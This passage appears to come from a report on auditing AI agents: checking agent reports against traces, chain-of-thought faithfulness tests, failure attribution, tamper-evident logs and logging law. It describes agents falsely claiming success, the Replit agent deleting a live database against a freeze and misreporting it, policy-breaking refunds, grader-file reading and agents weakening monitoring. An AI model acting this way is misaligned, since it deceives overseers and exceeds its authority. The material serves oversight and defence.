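*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared a strong and a weak agent on the same 361 desktop tasks. The strong agent was a pipeline built on the model qwen3.7-plus, and the weak one was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

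| | qwen3.7-plus pipeline | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 | 113 |
| Claims of success | 331 | 214 |
| False claims of success | 64 | 118 |
| Declarations of failure | 0 | 142 |

The strong agent failed in 71 runs. It claimed success in 64 of them, ran out of steps in six, and hit a content filter in one. It had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls.

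Kumar and colleagues' numbers don't quite support their conclusion that greater capability removed the agent's willingness to report trouble. The weak agent reached the limit of 100 steps in 147 runs, and these plus its 214 claims of success add up to exactly 361. Its 142 declarations of failure therefore probably came from runs that had used up their steps, which makes them weak evidence of candour. The strong pipeline also had a separate stage that checked each task before starting and correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks.

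In their data, the strong agent's claims of success were right 88 percent of the time when it made them within ten steps, but only 41 percent of the time after more than fifty. A team that can't check every claim should start with the longest runs.

### Checking a report claim by claim

Suppose the refund agent closes its run with a note to the support team: "I have refunded the lamp and emailed the customer." The shop can check a note like this in five steps:

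1. Split the report into claims that could each be true or false separately.
2. Find the span that carried out each claimed action, and confirm that it concerns the right order, item and time.
3. If the claim is about the state of the world, read that state again from the system that holds it.
4. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence.
5. Look through the trace for consequential actions that the report leaves out.

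The trace of the lamp refund has eight spans, and none of them calls an email tool. The result of the check might be:

| Claim | Trace | Fresh reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent issued a refund | s7, `issue_refund`, status "ok" | Payment service: one refund, R-5510, accepted | Supported |
| The refund is for the broken lamp | s7: item 1, 40 euros | Payment service: item 1; customer's photo: a brass lamp | Supported, if the photo shows the lamp from this order |
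| The agent emailed the customer | No such span | Mail service: no message to this customer | Contradicted |

The missing span alone would not contradict the third claim, because traces can lose spans. If the shop couldn't read the mail service's log, the right verdict would be "without evidence". The harness could then send the email itself or remove the claim from the note.

The second step guards against matching a claim to the wrong evidence. If the customer had received a refund for another order last week, a careless check might find that refund and accept the first claim. Only the third step would have caught the forged confirmations, because in that case the trace itself contained a success response.

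An agent's claim about an outcome needs evidence that the agent checked it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which also uses SWE-chat, describes an agent that reported "All tests pass." Its log showed several text searches through the test files, but no command that ran the tests. Another agent reported that it had created a pull request (a proposed change to a project), but its log contained only commands that inspected existing work.

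The fifth step matters because reports are very short compared with the work. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured, the median agent took 59 actions and made four claims, and on average a report referred to only about one action in eleven. A report doesn't need to list every file the agent opened, but the reader needs to know if the agent deleted one.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the logged actions. Agreement between the plan and the report is therefore poor evidence that the report is accurate.

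### Automating the check

Ordinary code can do much of this checking for refunds, because the claims are few and predictable. For longer reports, a team will probably need a model to split the text into claims and compare each one with the log, but the model can accept far too many claims as supported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. In a sample of 99, the model marked 67 percent as supported, while a person reading the same logs marked 36 percent. Agreement between the two was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.19.

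Yang and colleagues got much better results with a detector built on GPT-6 Astra. It reads the report and the complete log up to that point, looks for the four problems in their classification, and has to quote evidence for each verdict. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, those figures were 60 and 79 percent.

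Comparing the two studies isn't fair, because the 99 claims were among the hardest and the models differ in strength. The comparison within the second study suggests that specific instructions help a lot, though the researchers developed the instructions and tested the detector on sessions from the same collection. A claim checker is a judge model, so teams should calibrate it on their own reports.

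Strict checkers also produce false alarms. The detector flagged a claim that installing software had created a file, because no later step confirmed that the file existed. The human annotators accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file.

For routine work, the shop can avoid most of the problem by having the harness write the factual part of the report from the records: "Refund R-5510 for item 1, 40 euros: accepted. Email: not sent." The model can still write the greeting and the apology.

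### Testing whether a stated reason is faithful

Stated reasoning is faithful if it names what actually led the model to its choice. This is different from being correct or convincing. For example, an agent that refunds the first lamp on a list because it is first could write "the photo matches the brass lamp", which is true and sounds sensible but played no part in the choice.

Nobody can tell from a model's stated reasoning what caused its answer, so researchers change something in the prompt and observe the effect. In the most common test, they ask a question, then ask it again with an added cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the cue.

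The cue in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) is a sentence at the end of the question where the user suggests an answer but adds "I'm not sure". The researchers kept cases where the model was wrong without the cue and right with it, and used a list of phrases such as "hint" and "the user" to exclude reasoning that mentioned the cue.

*CRoS* (2026) does the reverse, adding a cue for a wrong answer to questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the model's own errors don't blur the result. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model is unlikely to arrive at the suggested answer by chance. A judge model then decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue's influence. The score is:

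```
faithfulness = answers that followed the cue, with the cue acknowledged
               / all answers that followed the cue
```

The shop could run the same test on 200 old requests that include a photo and have item 1 as the right answer. It would add an internal note saying "probably item 2" to each request. Suppose the agent switches to item 2 in 40 cases and mentions the note in 10 of them. The score is 10/40, or 25 percent. The other 160 cases don't count, because the note had no visible effect. Some of the 40 switches could be chance, since the agent has only two lamps to choose from. The shop should therefore also repeat the requests without the note and count how often the answer changes anyway.

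According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), experiments of this kind in 2023 and 2025 showed that language models frequently follow a cue without mentioning it in their reasoning. Anthropic ran the 2025 experiments, which included models trained to reason at length before answering. The experiments used questions with added hints, and a score from such a test doesn't transfer to refunds or to a newer model. The score also describes the model's average behaviour, so it can't show whether the reason in a particular decision record is faithful.

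### When the log contains only part of the reasoning

Several providers don't return the full text of a model's reasoning. The harness may instead receive a summary, or an encrypted block that it can send back with the next request but can't read. The reasoning was also hidden in all of Solozobov's sample traces.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found separate thinking text in only 670 of 5,851 sessions in the SWE-chat data. The median entry was 40 characters long, which they consider a sign that the entries are summaries.

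A summary adds another step at which information can get lost. If the full reasoning contained "I can't open the photo, so I'll assume item 1", the summary might keep only "chose item 1". A cue test on such a log measures the model and the summary together, because either could have omitted the cue. An auditor can't use an encrypted block, but the harness may need to keep it to continue a conversation.

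An empty reasoning field doesn't mean that the model chose without reasoning, so the log should record for each entry whether the reasoning is complete, summarised, encrypted or missing. Comparing billed tokens with logged tokens can reveal missing reasoning as well as missing spans.

### Reasoning reconstructed afterwards

Some models write no reasoning, and asking them for it can change their answers. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead tries to reconstruct the reasoning after the run. A second copy of the model, with the same settings, receives the original prompt and output and writes a chain of reasoning that connects them. If the model can't fill in text between a given beginning and end, the copy reasons through the prompt from the start, and the system discards any attempt that reaches a different answer.

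The system repeats this until it has ten explanations that pass a further test. For this test, the system hides one part of the prompt at a time and measures how much the probability of the original output changes. A judge model then rejects explanations that omit the influential parts or emphasise unimportant ones. Another model summarises what the ten accepted explanations have in common.

In the lamp refund, if the second copy sees the photo and a refund for item 1, it will probably write that the photo matches the brass lamp, even if the original agent ignored the photo. Hiding the photo would show whether the agent used it, because an agent that always picks the first lamp would make the same choice without it. The shop could test this without reconstructed text, for example by replaying the request with a photo of the ceramic lamp.

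The evidence for reconstructed reasoning is weak so far. Rombaut and colleagues used it to give coding agents hints for a second attempt at finding a bug. One agent found the right place in 75 of 103 cases with these hints, and in 71 with hints based on its answer alone. For another agent, the figures were 34 and 33 of 57 cases. Neither difference is statistically significant.

They also compared reconstructed reasoning with the reasoning that Qwen3-8B writes when its thinking mode is on. The model gave the same answer with and without thinking on 307 of 374 questions. For those 307, a judge model rated the two explanations equivalent in 212 cases and different in 95. Rombaut and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction may be more accurate when they differ, since a model's own reasoning can be unfaithful. But the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether either is.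 Both could be accurate if the thinking mode reached the same answer by a different route.

The experiments used small or old models, mainly from the GPT-3.5 family. AlSayyad and colleagues add that work like this remains separate from monitoring live agents. A team that adds a reconstruction to a decision record should keep it apart from anything the agent wrote at the time.

### How much weight reasoning text can bear

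One argument for using reasoning text as evidence is that agents sometimes describe their difficulties in it. In the runs that Kumar and colleagues studied, one agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later declared the task done. Phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "not working", appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs and 131 of the 290 successful ones. Failed runs were 2.4 times longer and contained about seven times as many of these phrases on average, or about three times as many per step. Of the 64 final reports that falsely claimed success, 61 mentioned no obstacle.

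Evidence also suggests that faithfulness depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. An agent handling an order with three discounts and a partial return may need to write out the calculation, and an error in the text will probably carry through to the amount. The agent can choose between two lamps without writing out any steps, so the text may have little to do with the choice. The paper also mentions a finding that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

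The opposing view is that readable reasons make people trust decisions nobody has checked, and the same data gives it some support. If the shop reviewed every run that contained such a phrase, it would find 59 failures in 190 runs, or 31 percent, compared with 20 percent for runs chosen at random. It would also miss the 12 failures that contained no such phrase.

The phrases also added almost nothing to simpler signals. Kumar and colleagues measured how often a risk score ranks a failed run above a successful one, where 50 percent is chance. A score based only on the number of steps and tokens did so 79.4 percent of the time, and adding signals from the reasoning and from repeated actions raised this to 79.7 percent. Their search for fixed phrases was crude, and a model that read the whole text might find more. But some errors occur without any unusual behaviour. In one document-editing task,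 the agent carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about the required style.

The two views disagree mainly about how the shop may use the agent's text to make decisions, and less about what a log should contain. The shop can safely stop a refund when the agent admits to an assumption, such as "I'll assume item 1", because a false alarm leads to only one extra question. But a claim such as "the photo matches the brass lamp" shouldn't replace a check. For an expensive item, the shop can have a person compare the photo with the product picture before they read the agent's reason.

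## Using the records after a failure: finding the cause and proving what happened

Comparing an agent's report with the records can reveal that a run failed, but not why. To find the cause, someone has to go back through the trace. If money is in dispute, an auditor or a court may also need the trace as evidence, and will ask whether anyone could have changed it.

### From a failed run to a regression test

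Suppose the customer mentions that the broken lamp cost 65 euros, which makes it item 2. The agent refunds item 1 instead:

```
1  model    requests the order
2  tool     returns item 1 (40 euros) and item 2 (65 euros)
3  model    notes "broken lamp = item 1" and requests the policy
4  tool     returns the policy
5  model    requests a refund of 65 euros for item 1
6  harness  rejects the call: 65 is not the price of item 1
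7  model    requests a refund of 40 euros for item 1
8  tool     issues the refund
9  model    tells the customer that the refund is on its way
```

The only visible error is at step 6. A developer who starts there might conclude that the agent gets amounts wrong and have the harness fill in the price. The error would then disappear from the traces, but the agent would still refund the wrong lamp, because the mistake happened at step 3.

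A more reliable procedure has five steps:

1. Save the trace and the versions of the model, harness and policy, and suspend automatic deletion.
2. Reproduce the failure in a test copy of the shop's systems.
3. Find the first step after which the run was unlikely to succeed.
4. Name the type of fault.
5. Turn the case into a regression test, which the team repeats after every change to the agent.

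For the second step, the harness can replay the run by giving the model the recorded tool results instead of making live calls. If the model makes a call that isn't in the recording, the test copy has to supply the result. The model may also make different choices during the replay. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which frontier models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96 percent of the time. Vendors can also update a hosted model without notice, so a different result on replay may come from chance or from a new model.

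A single replay is therefore weak evidence. For the third step, the shop can keep the trace up to a certain point, let the agent continue from there 20 times, and count the correct outcomes. It might get:

| The agent continues after | Correct outcomes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Step 2 | 19 |
| Step 3 | 6 |
| Step 6 | 6 |
| Step 7 | 0 |

The main error was at step 3, when the agent matched the lamp to the wrong item. The rejection at step 6 gave it a chance to reconsider, but at step 7 it corrected the amount instead of the item. To fix this, the harness could make the agent compare the customer's description with every item before choosing one, and list both lamps with their prices in the error message.

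The regression test consists of the original message, the order and the postconditions. The agent fails about one time in 20 when run from step 2, so even without a repair it would pass a single test about 95 percent of the time, and the shop needs the 59 passes in a row calculated earlier. The shop should also vary the sequence of the lamps and their prices, or the team may repair only this one case.

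### Errors that surface late

Runs with several agents often contain many errors, and most of them are consequences of an earlier one. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked every failure in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an "orchestrator" directs agents that browse the web, read files and run code. They found 295 failures, nearly seven per run. In one run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned around it. The most conspicuous event came much later, at step 51, when a safety filter blocked the run, and the researchers' own diagnostic tool identified the filter as the cause instead of the earlier assumption.

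The cause can also be a step that produced no error message. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces a wrong answer about how many films appeared in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and included the film below it. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six. Every tool worked, so finding the mistake requires comparing the table with the later reasoning.

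Which step counts as the cause depends on the definition. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed, while Barke and colleagues look for the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover. In one run, human annotators blamed a step, but the orchestrator later recovered from it by switching to another agent. Barke and colleagues instead blamed a later step, where the orchestrator invented a file path.

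### Naming the fault

Labelling faults lets a team count how often each type occurs and decide who should repair it. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy summarised in *Failure as a Process* (2026), lists 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, covering system design, coordination between agents and verification of the result.

Barke and colleagues sort failures into nine types. They label every failure in a run and take the label of the step that made the run fail as the root cause. Step 3 of the lamp run would count as misinterpreting a tool's output, because the order showed which lamp cost 65 euros. Other types include invented information, failure to follow the plan, and an under-specified request. When they applied their tool to 1,022 traces from the MAST collection, 7.6 percent received a label with no MAST counterpart.

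In 39 failed retail runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the most common type of failure was the under-specified request, at 33 percent. An example is a request to refund "the broken lamp" with no photo or price. Barke and colleagues reported results by failure type for two versions of their tool, and neither version labelled any of the under-specified requests correctly. To find these failures, the shop would probably do better to search its decision records for refunds that rest on an assumption than to rely on such a tool.

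### How well software finds the decisive step

Two benchmarks from 2025 showed how difficult it is to automate finding the cause of a failure. Who&When contains 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Ren and colleagues report that the best early method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of runs but the right step in only 14.2 percent. In TRAIL, models had to both locate and classify the errors in 148 traces, and the best model scored 11 percent.

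Stronger models alone haven't solved failure attribution. When Deng and colleagues gave three 2026 models the whole trace and asked for the decisive step, accuracy on Who&When was only 15 to 18 percent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found no consistent gain from larger models.

Better methods have helped more. AgentRx turns tool descriptions, company policy and the trace into checkable rules. If an agent reports "11 available T-shirt options", for example, one rule recounts the options in the tool's response. A judge model then uses the violations to help identify the decisive step. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) similarly extracts rules from an agent's prompts and checks its traces against them. DeFA maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then follows suspicious events back to their sources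 and forward to their effects.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses failures without a language model. It learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments distinguish the decisive step from the others in the same run, and takes about 9 milliseconds per trace.

| Method | Failed runs | Origin of the failure | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best early method | Who&When, 184 | Natural | 14.2% |
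| DeFA | Who&When, 184 | Natural | 52.7% |
| AgentRx | τ-bench retail, 39 | Natural | 42.7% |
| AgentRx | Magentic-One, 44 | Natural | 36.4% |
| AgentRx | Cloud incidents, 42 | Natural | 82.5% |
| RecordRoute | TraceElephant, 218 | Natural | 27.1% |
| RecordRoute | CatchBench, 126 | Natural | 37.5% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, 300 | Injected | 80.3% |
| RecordRoute | Who&When Pro, 6,257 | Injected | 90.9% |

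The high score on cloud incidents is less impressive than it looks, because the median run there has only three steps and a judge without the rules already scores 80.2 percent. The other high scores come from injected errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's designers insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. This makes the labels certain, unlike those for natural failures, but may make the task easier.

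Run length explains part of the gap, since the injected runs average about 6 steps and those in TraceElephant about 27. But CatchBench runs average only 9 steps, and RecordRoute still finds the right step less than half as often there as on injected errors. Less training data can't fully explain the gap either, because Qwen2.5-14B, without this training, also drops from 62 percent on Who&When Pro to 24 percent on TraceElephant. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words in the injected runs, RecordRoute still reached 86.8 percent, which suggests that inserting errors leaves recognisable patterns. On agent frameworks that weren't in its training data, it found the right step in 49.0 percent of runs, slightly below the 49.4 percent that always guessing the last step would have scored.

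On runs of realistic length, the best current methods find the exact step that caused a natural failure between a quarter and half of the time. That is accurate enough to produce a shortlist, and RecordRoute's top three candidates included the decisive step in 78 percent of CatchBench runs, compared with 35 percent for random guesses. People took 20 to 24 minutes per trace to label the AgentRx runs, whereas the tool's cheaper version costs 18 cents. An inexact diagnosis can also help the agent. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes lessons for agents, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual method.

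Very long traces don't fit into a model's context window, so *SAFARI* gives the diagnosing model tools to search the trace piece by piece and a short-term memory for what it has found. The records themselves may limit diagnosis more than the size of the context window does. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which traces in today's standard formats were far better for detecting a failure than for locating its origin.

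### Searching many runs at once

Diagnosing one run doesn't show whether the fault is common. OpenAI advises developers to look for recurring behaviour across all their traces, such as a specialist agent that keeps missing the same signal.

*Insights Generator* (2026) divides this search between two kinds of agent. "Scouts" read samples of traces and propose patterns, and "investigators" test each pattern against every trace, so each finding comes with a measured frequency. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) calculates how often runs fail when a given component has an error, then groups similar traces and selects a few from each group for closer reading.

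In the shop, 300 of 10,000 runs might contain a rejected refund call, and 120 of these might end with the wrong refund, compared with 80 of the other 9,700. Wrong refunds would then be almost 50 times as common in runs with a rejection (40 percent against 0.8 percent). A rejection is an excellent signal for choosing which runs to read, but the nine-step example shows that it isn't the cause. *Failure as a Process* mentions a similar problem in a study of 9,374 coding runs, where the often-reported link between long runs and failure reversed once the researchers accounted for task difficulty.

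Simple checks also work at this scale. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions, repeated every one to three days. The team searched for sessions with more than one final result, attempts to read the grader's files, and large groups of sessions with the same score, which usually meant that one constant answer earned that score. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the submitted work from its edit history to see what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

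### Why benchmark scores need logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass rate alone supports none of the conclusions people draw from it. The score may misstate the agent's ability because the agent found a shortcut or the grader was faulty. The ability may not carry over to real use. A good score can also hide dangerous actions the agent took.

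They tested this on the airline tasks of τ-bench, with 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, had judge models read the logs, and checked each flagged task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine had a reference answer that broke the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 (the chance of five successes in a row) from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

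The new average implies a pass^5 of about 1.6 percent on the faulty tasks, so nearly all of the increase comes from removing tasks that agents almost never passed reliably. Because the search started from tasks with low scores, it could easily have missed faulty tasks that were too easy, such as ones an agent passes by doing nothing.

The logs also showed a weakness that didn't show up in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo broke the rules about four times as often, granting refunds, credits or upgrades that the policy didn't allow.

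Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding which conclusion to test with the logs, because this determines which mistakes matter. Someone looking for deleted databases can tolerate false alarms, which a person can quickly dismiss, but not missed cases. The logs must include the full instructions and the grader's decision. People should check a sample of the judge's labels, preferably from runs that weren't used to write the rubric. The analyst should also compare how common the behaviour is in passed and failed runs, because cheating that occurs only in failed runs, for example, doesn't inflate the score.

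One objection is that judge models make their own errors and that reading million-token logs is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising one behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs carefully is more useful than additional runs. The first point holds only if the judge has precise instructions, as the studies of false completion claims showed. The cost doesn't seem prohibitive, since *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited all 1,300 runs of a benchmark of very long programming tasks. Its judge gave each run a suspicion score of 0 for honest work, about 0.3 for a first step towards cheating, and 0.85 or more if the submitted work deliberately bypassed the tests.

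### What the Replit records could establish

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it still ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him the data could not be recovered, but he restored it.

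The public evidence is mainly Lemkin's posts, which include screenshots of the conversation, and Replit's statements. It shows that the database disappeared, that Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and that no technical control had stopped the agent from changing live data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

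The evidence doesn't establish why the agent ran the deletion commands. When asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", and news reports repeated the word. But an explanation written after the event isn't a record of what led to the commands. The agent also falsely claimed that the data was lost, which is another reason not to rely on its account. An outsider would need to see the permissions in force at the time of the deletion and the prompt at that moment, to check whether it still included the freeze. In the reconstruction study described earlier, public reports of the incident yielded less than half of a complete record.

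### Making changes to the log visible

A log is better evidence if nobody can alter it unnoticed. One method is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short value of fixed length, and changing a single character produces a completely different value. If *e*ᵢ is log entry *i*, each entry gets a value that also depends on the previous one:

```
h_0 = a fixed starting value
h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)
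```

Suppose entry 2 records a refund for item 1, and someone later edits the entry to show item 2 instead. Recomputing the chain gives a different *h*₂, which changes *h*₃ and every value after it. An auditor who kept a copy of the original last value will see that the recomputed one doesn't match. With a sound hash function, nobody can find a different entry 2 that gives the same *h*₂.

The auditor's copy is essential because anyone who controls the whole log could change entry 2 and recompute all the later values, producing a chain that looks intact. The shop should send the latest value to an outside party or to storage that doesn't allow overwriting, perhaps every minute. Entries added since the last copy remain unprotected.

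The chain proves that the entries up to that copy, and their order, haven't changed since. It doesn't prove that the entries were true, and it can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the harness issues a refund without writing an entry, the chain links the previous entry directly to the next one. To find the missing entry, the shop has to compare the log with records someone else keeps, such as the payment service's list of refunds. Ren and colleagues point to a stronger version of this check, in which the receiving service signs a receipt for each action.

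The agent should not be able to edit its log or switch it off. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases where its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring of their work. An agent that can run shell commands could likewise tamper with a log file on its own machine. It is safer for the harness to use credentials the agent can't read to send entries to a separate service, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. Ren and colleagues classify a record as the agent's own account if the agent can rewrite it, however detailed the record is.

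### Personal data, secrets and retention

A useful trace of the lamp refund contains the customer's name, message and photo, and the photo may show an address label in the background. Tool calls can also contain passwords and access keys, which anyone who can read the traces could use.

The harness should remove secrets before it writes the trace, because copies spread quickly to dashboards and backups. Fixed patterns catch most keys and card numbers, but often miss personal details in free text or images. The harness can replace a customer's name and email address with a consistent code, such as C-204, so an investigator can still connect that customer's runs. Too much redaction makes diagnosis impossible. For example, if the harness masks item numbers, nobody can tell which lamp the agent refunded.

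Outside reviewers may need the full transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising them and giving independent evaluators controlled access, instead of publishing everything or nothing.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation may keep personal data only as long as it needs it, and people can often demand its deletion. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks everything after it, so the shop can store the message separately, together with a random number, and put only the hash of both in the chain. It can then delete the message and the number and leave the chain intact. Without the random number, someone could recover a deleted phone number by hashing every possible one.

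Different records can have different lifetimes. For the platform with 100,000 runs a day, keeping one copy of every message for 90 days takes about 1 TB. A year of decision records for refunds takes less than 4 GB, so the platform could keep them until the period for legal claims has passed. When an incident occurs, someone has to make sure that nothing related to it is deleted.

### Who has to keep logs by law

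The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses a person's creditworthiness, and AI that is a safety component in certain regulated products.

| Article | Who it applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or have it developed | Design it to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
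| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

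The list doesn't include an agent that refunds lamps or, as Ren and colleagues note, algorithmic trading. Trading firms have separate record-keeping duties, however. In the United States, broker-dealers must either store electronic records so that nobody can overwrite them or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate any altered or deleted record. Neither the American rule nor the AI Act settles whether an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning count as records that a firm must keep.

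### What an independent reviewer needs

Finance has long required that someone other than the decision-maker can trace a decision to the evidence behind it. Ren and colleagues apply this requirement to trading agents and list five things a reviewer needs for each order: inputs with timestamps, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to its intent or authorization, the version and settings of the model, and any human approval or override. The studies they reviewed record at most three of the five. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, so individual classifications may be wrong.

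The reviewer also needs to know how far to trust each record. Ren and colleagues rank the evidence from weakest to strongest: the agent's own reasoning and confidence, the firm's internal logs, repeating the decision and inspecting the model, and outside confirmation such as a broker's statement. By this standard, a shop that checks a refund only against its own trace has weaker evidence than one that checks with the payment service.

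Their invented example shows why a reviewer has to search forwards as well as backwards. On day 1, a falsified headline about NVIDIA leads a trading agent to store the belief that the company has good prospects. The agent buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. A review begins on day 9, after a loss. Searching backwards leads to the headline. Searching forwards from the stored belief leads to both purchases and shows that a bond trade on day 4 didn't use it. This works only if each order's record lists the beliefs the agent read. The review also finds that the broker's statement shows 2,800 shares, while the agent's books show 3,000.

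The shop needs the same links if its agent has a memory. Suppose the agent once noted that customer C-204 "means the brass lamp". If the shop corrects one refund but leaves the note in memory, the note can still affect later refunds.

Nobody can read every decision a busy agent makes, so Ren and colleagues propose an auditing agent for the first pass. It would have read-only access, run on a different family of models from the agent it audits, and cite a record for every finding. A person would sign off on the result. They haven't built or tested the auditor. To test it, they suggest planting known faults in past trading data and counting how many of the affected decisions it finds.

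## Why agent platforms run agents more than they verify them

Ren and colleagues' auditing agent is only a proposal, but many companies already keep the traces it would read. Fewer of them check whether their agents' results are right, though how many fewer depends on what counts as a check.

### How large the gap is

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, surveyed 1,340 people between 18 November and 2 December 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. The table shows the main results. Offline evaluations run an agent on prepared test cases, and online evaluations score its live runs.

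| | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing of steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Some form of evaluation | 70.5% | 77.2% |
| Offline evaluations | 52.4% | not reported |
| Online evaluations | 37.3% | 44.8% |

LangChain contrasts the 89 percent of teams that have any kind of observability with the 52.4 percent that do one particular kind of evaluation. If any kind of evaluation counts, the gap is 18.5 percentage points, and about 17 among teams with agents in production.

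LangChain sells a product for both tracing and evaluation, so it benefits if readers think they need more of either. The survey was open to anyone, and 63 percent of respondents worked in technology. A team counts as evaluating even if a judge model only scores the tone of its agent's replies, so the share of teams that verify outcomes is probably lower.

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) collected survey answers on 86 deployed agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Only 31 people answered the survey question about how they check results, and they could choose several methods. Of these, 23 (74 percent) named human checking, 16 (52 percent) named judge models and 13 (42 percent) named fixed rules.

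Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known right answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare the results of giving two versions of an agent to different users. Every interviewed team that used a judge model also had people review some of the outputs.

These teams do verify their agents' work, but people do much of the checking. Teams also design their agents around human review, with 68 percent of the deployed agents taking at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Both surveys are from 2025, however, and platforms have added checks since.

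### What open-source agents test

An open-source project's tests are public, so researchers don't have to rely on what developers report. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 popular agents as they stood in May 2026.

| What the project contains | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or authorization controls | at least 143 | 91% |
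| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests against prompt injection and similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Developers of these projects more often limit what an agent may do than test what it does. One reason may be that a single approval prompt can cover every command, whatever the task, while a test covers only the cases somebody thought of.

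The counts show only that a test or control exists, so a project with one evaluation script counts the same as one with hundreds. Dai and colleagues also didn't measure how often their reviewers agreed on the labels.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how thorough the tests are in ten widely used agents. They focused on the part of the harness that depends on the model's output, such as the code that parses a tool call and picks the function to run. On average, the developers' tests ran 44.3 percent of these lines. Xiong and colleagues then used mutation testing on the same code, and the tests caught 33.6 percent of the planted faults. The averages hide a wide range:

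| Agent | Lines run by tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 68.1% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| SWE-agent | 44.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 3.6% |

Tests of this code are laborious to write because they have to imitate a whole exchange. The fake model response must have the provider's format, the tool result must correspond to the right call, and the harness must be in the state earlier steps would have left it in. Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable parts for this, including a scripted fake model and local servers that stand in for real ones. OpenClaw's developers built such setups more or less case by case.

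Tests were also more thorough where a schema lists the possible inputs. In a sample of 700 points where the code branches, tests covered every outcome for 38 percent of those involving tool calls, but only 14 percent of those that coordinate the agent's steps.

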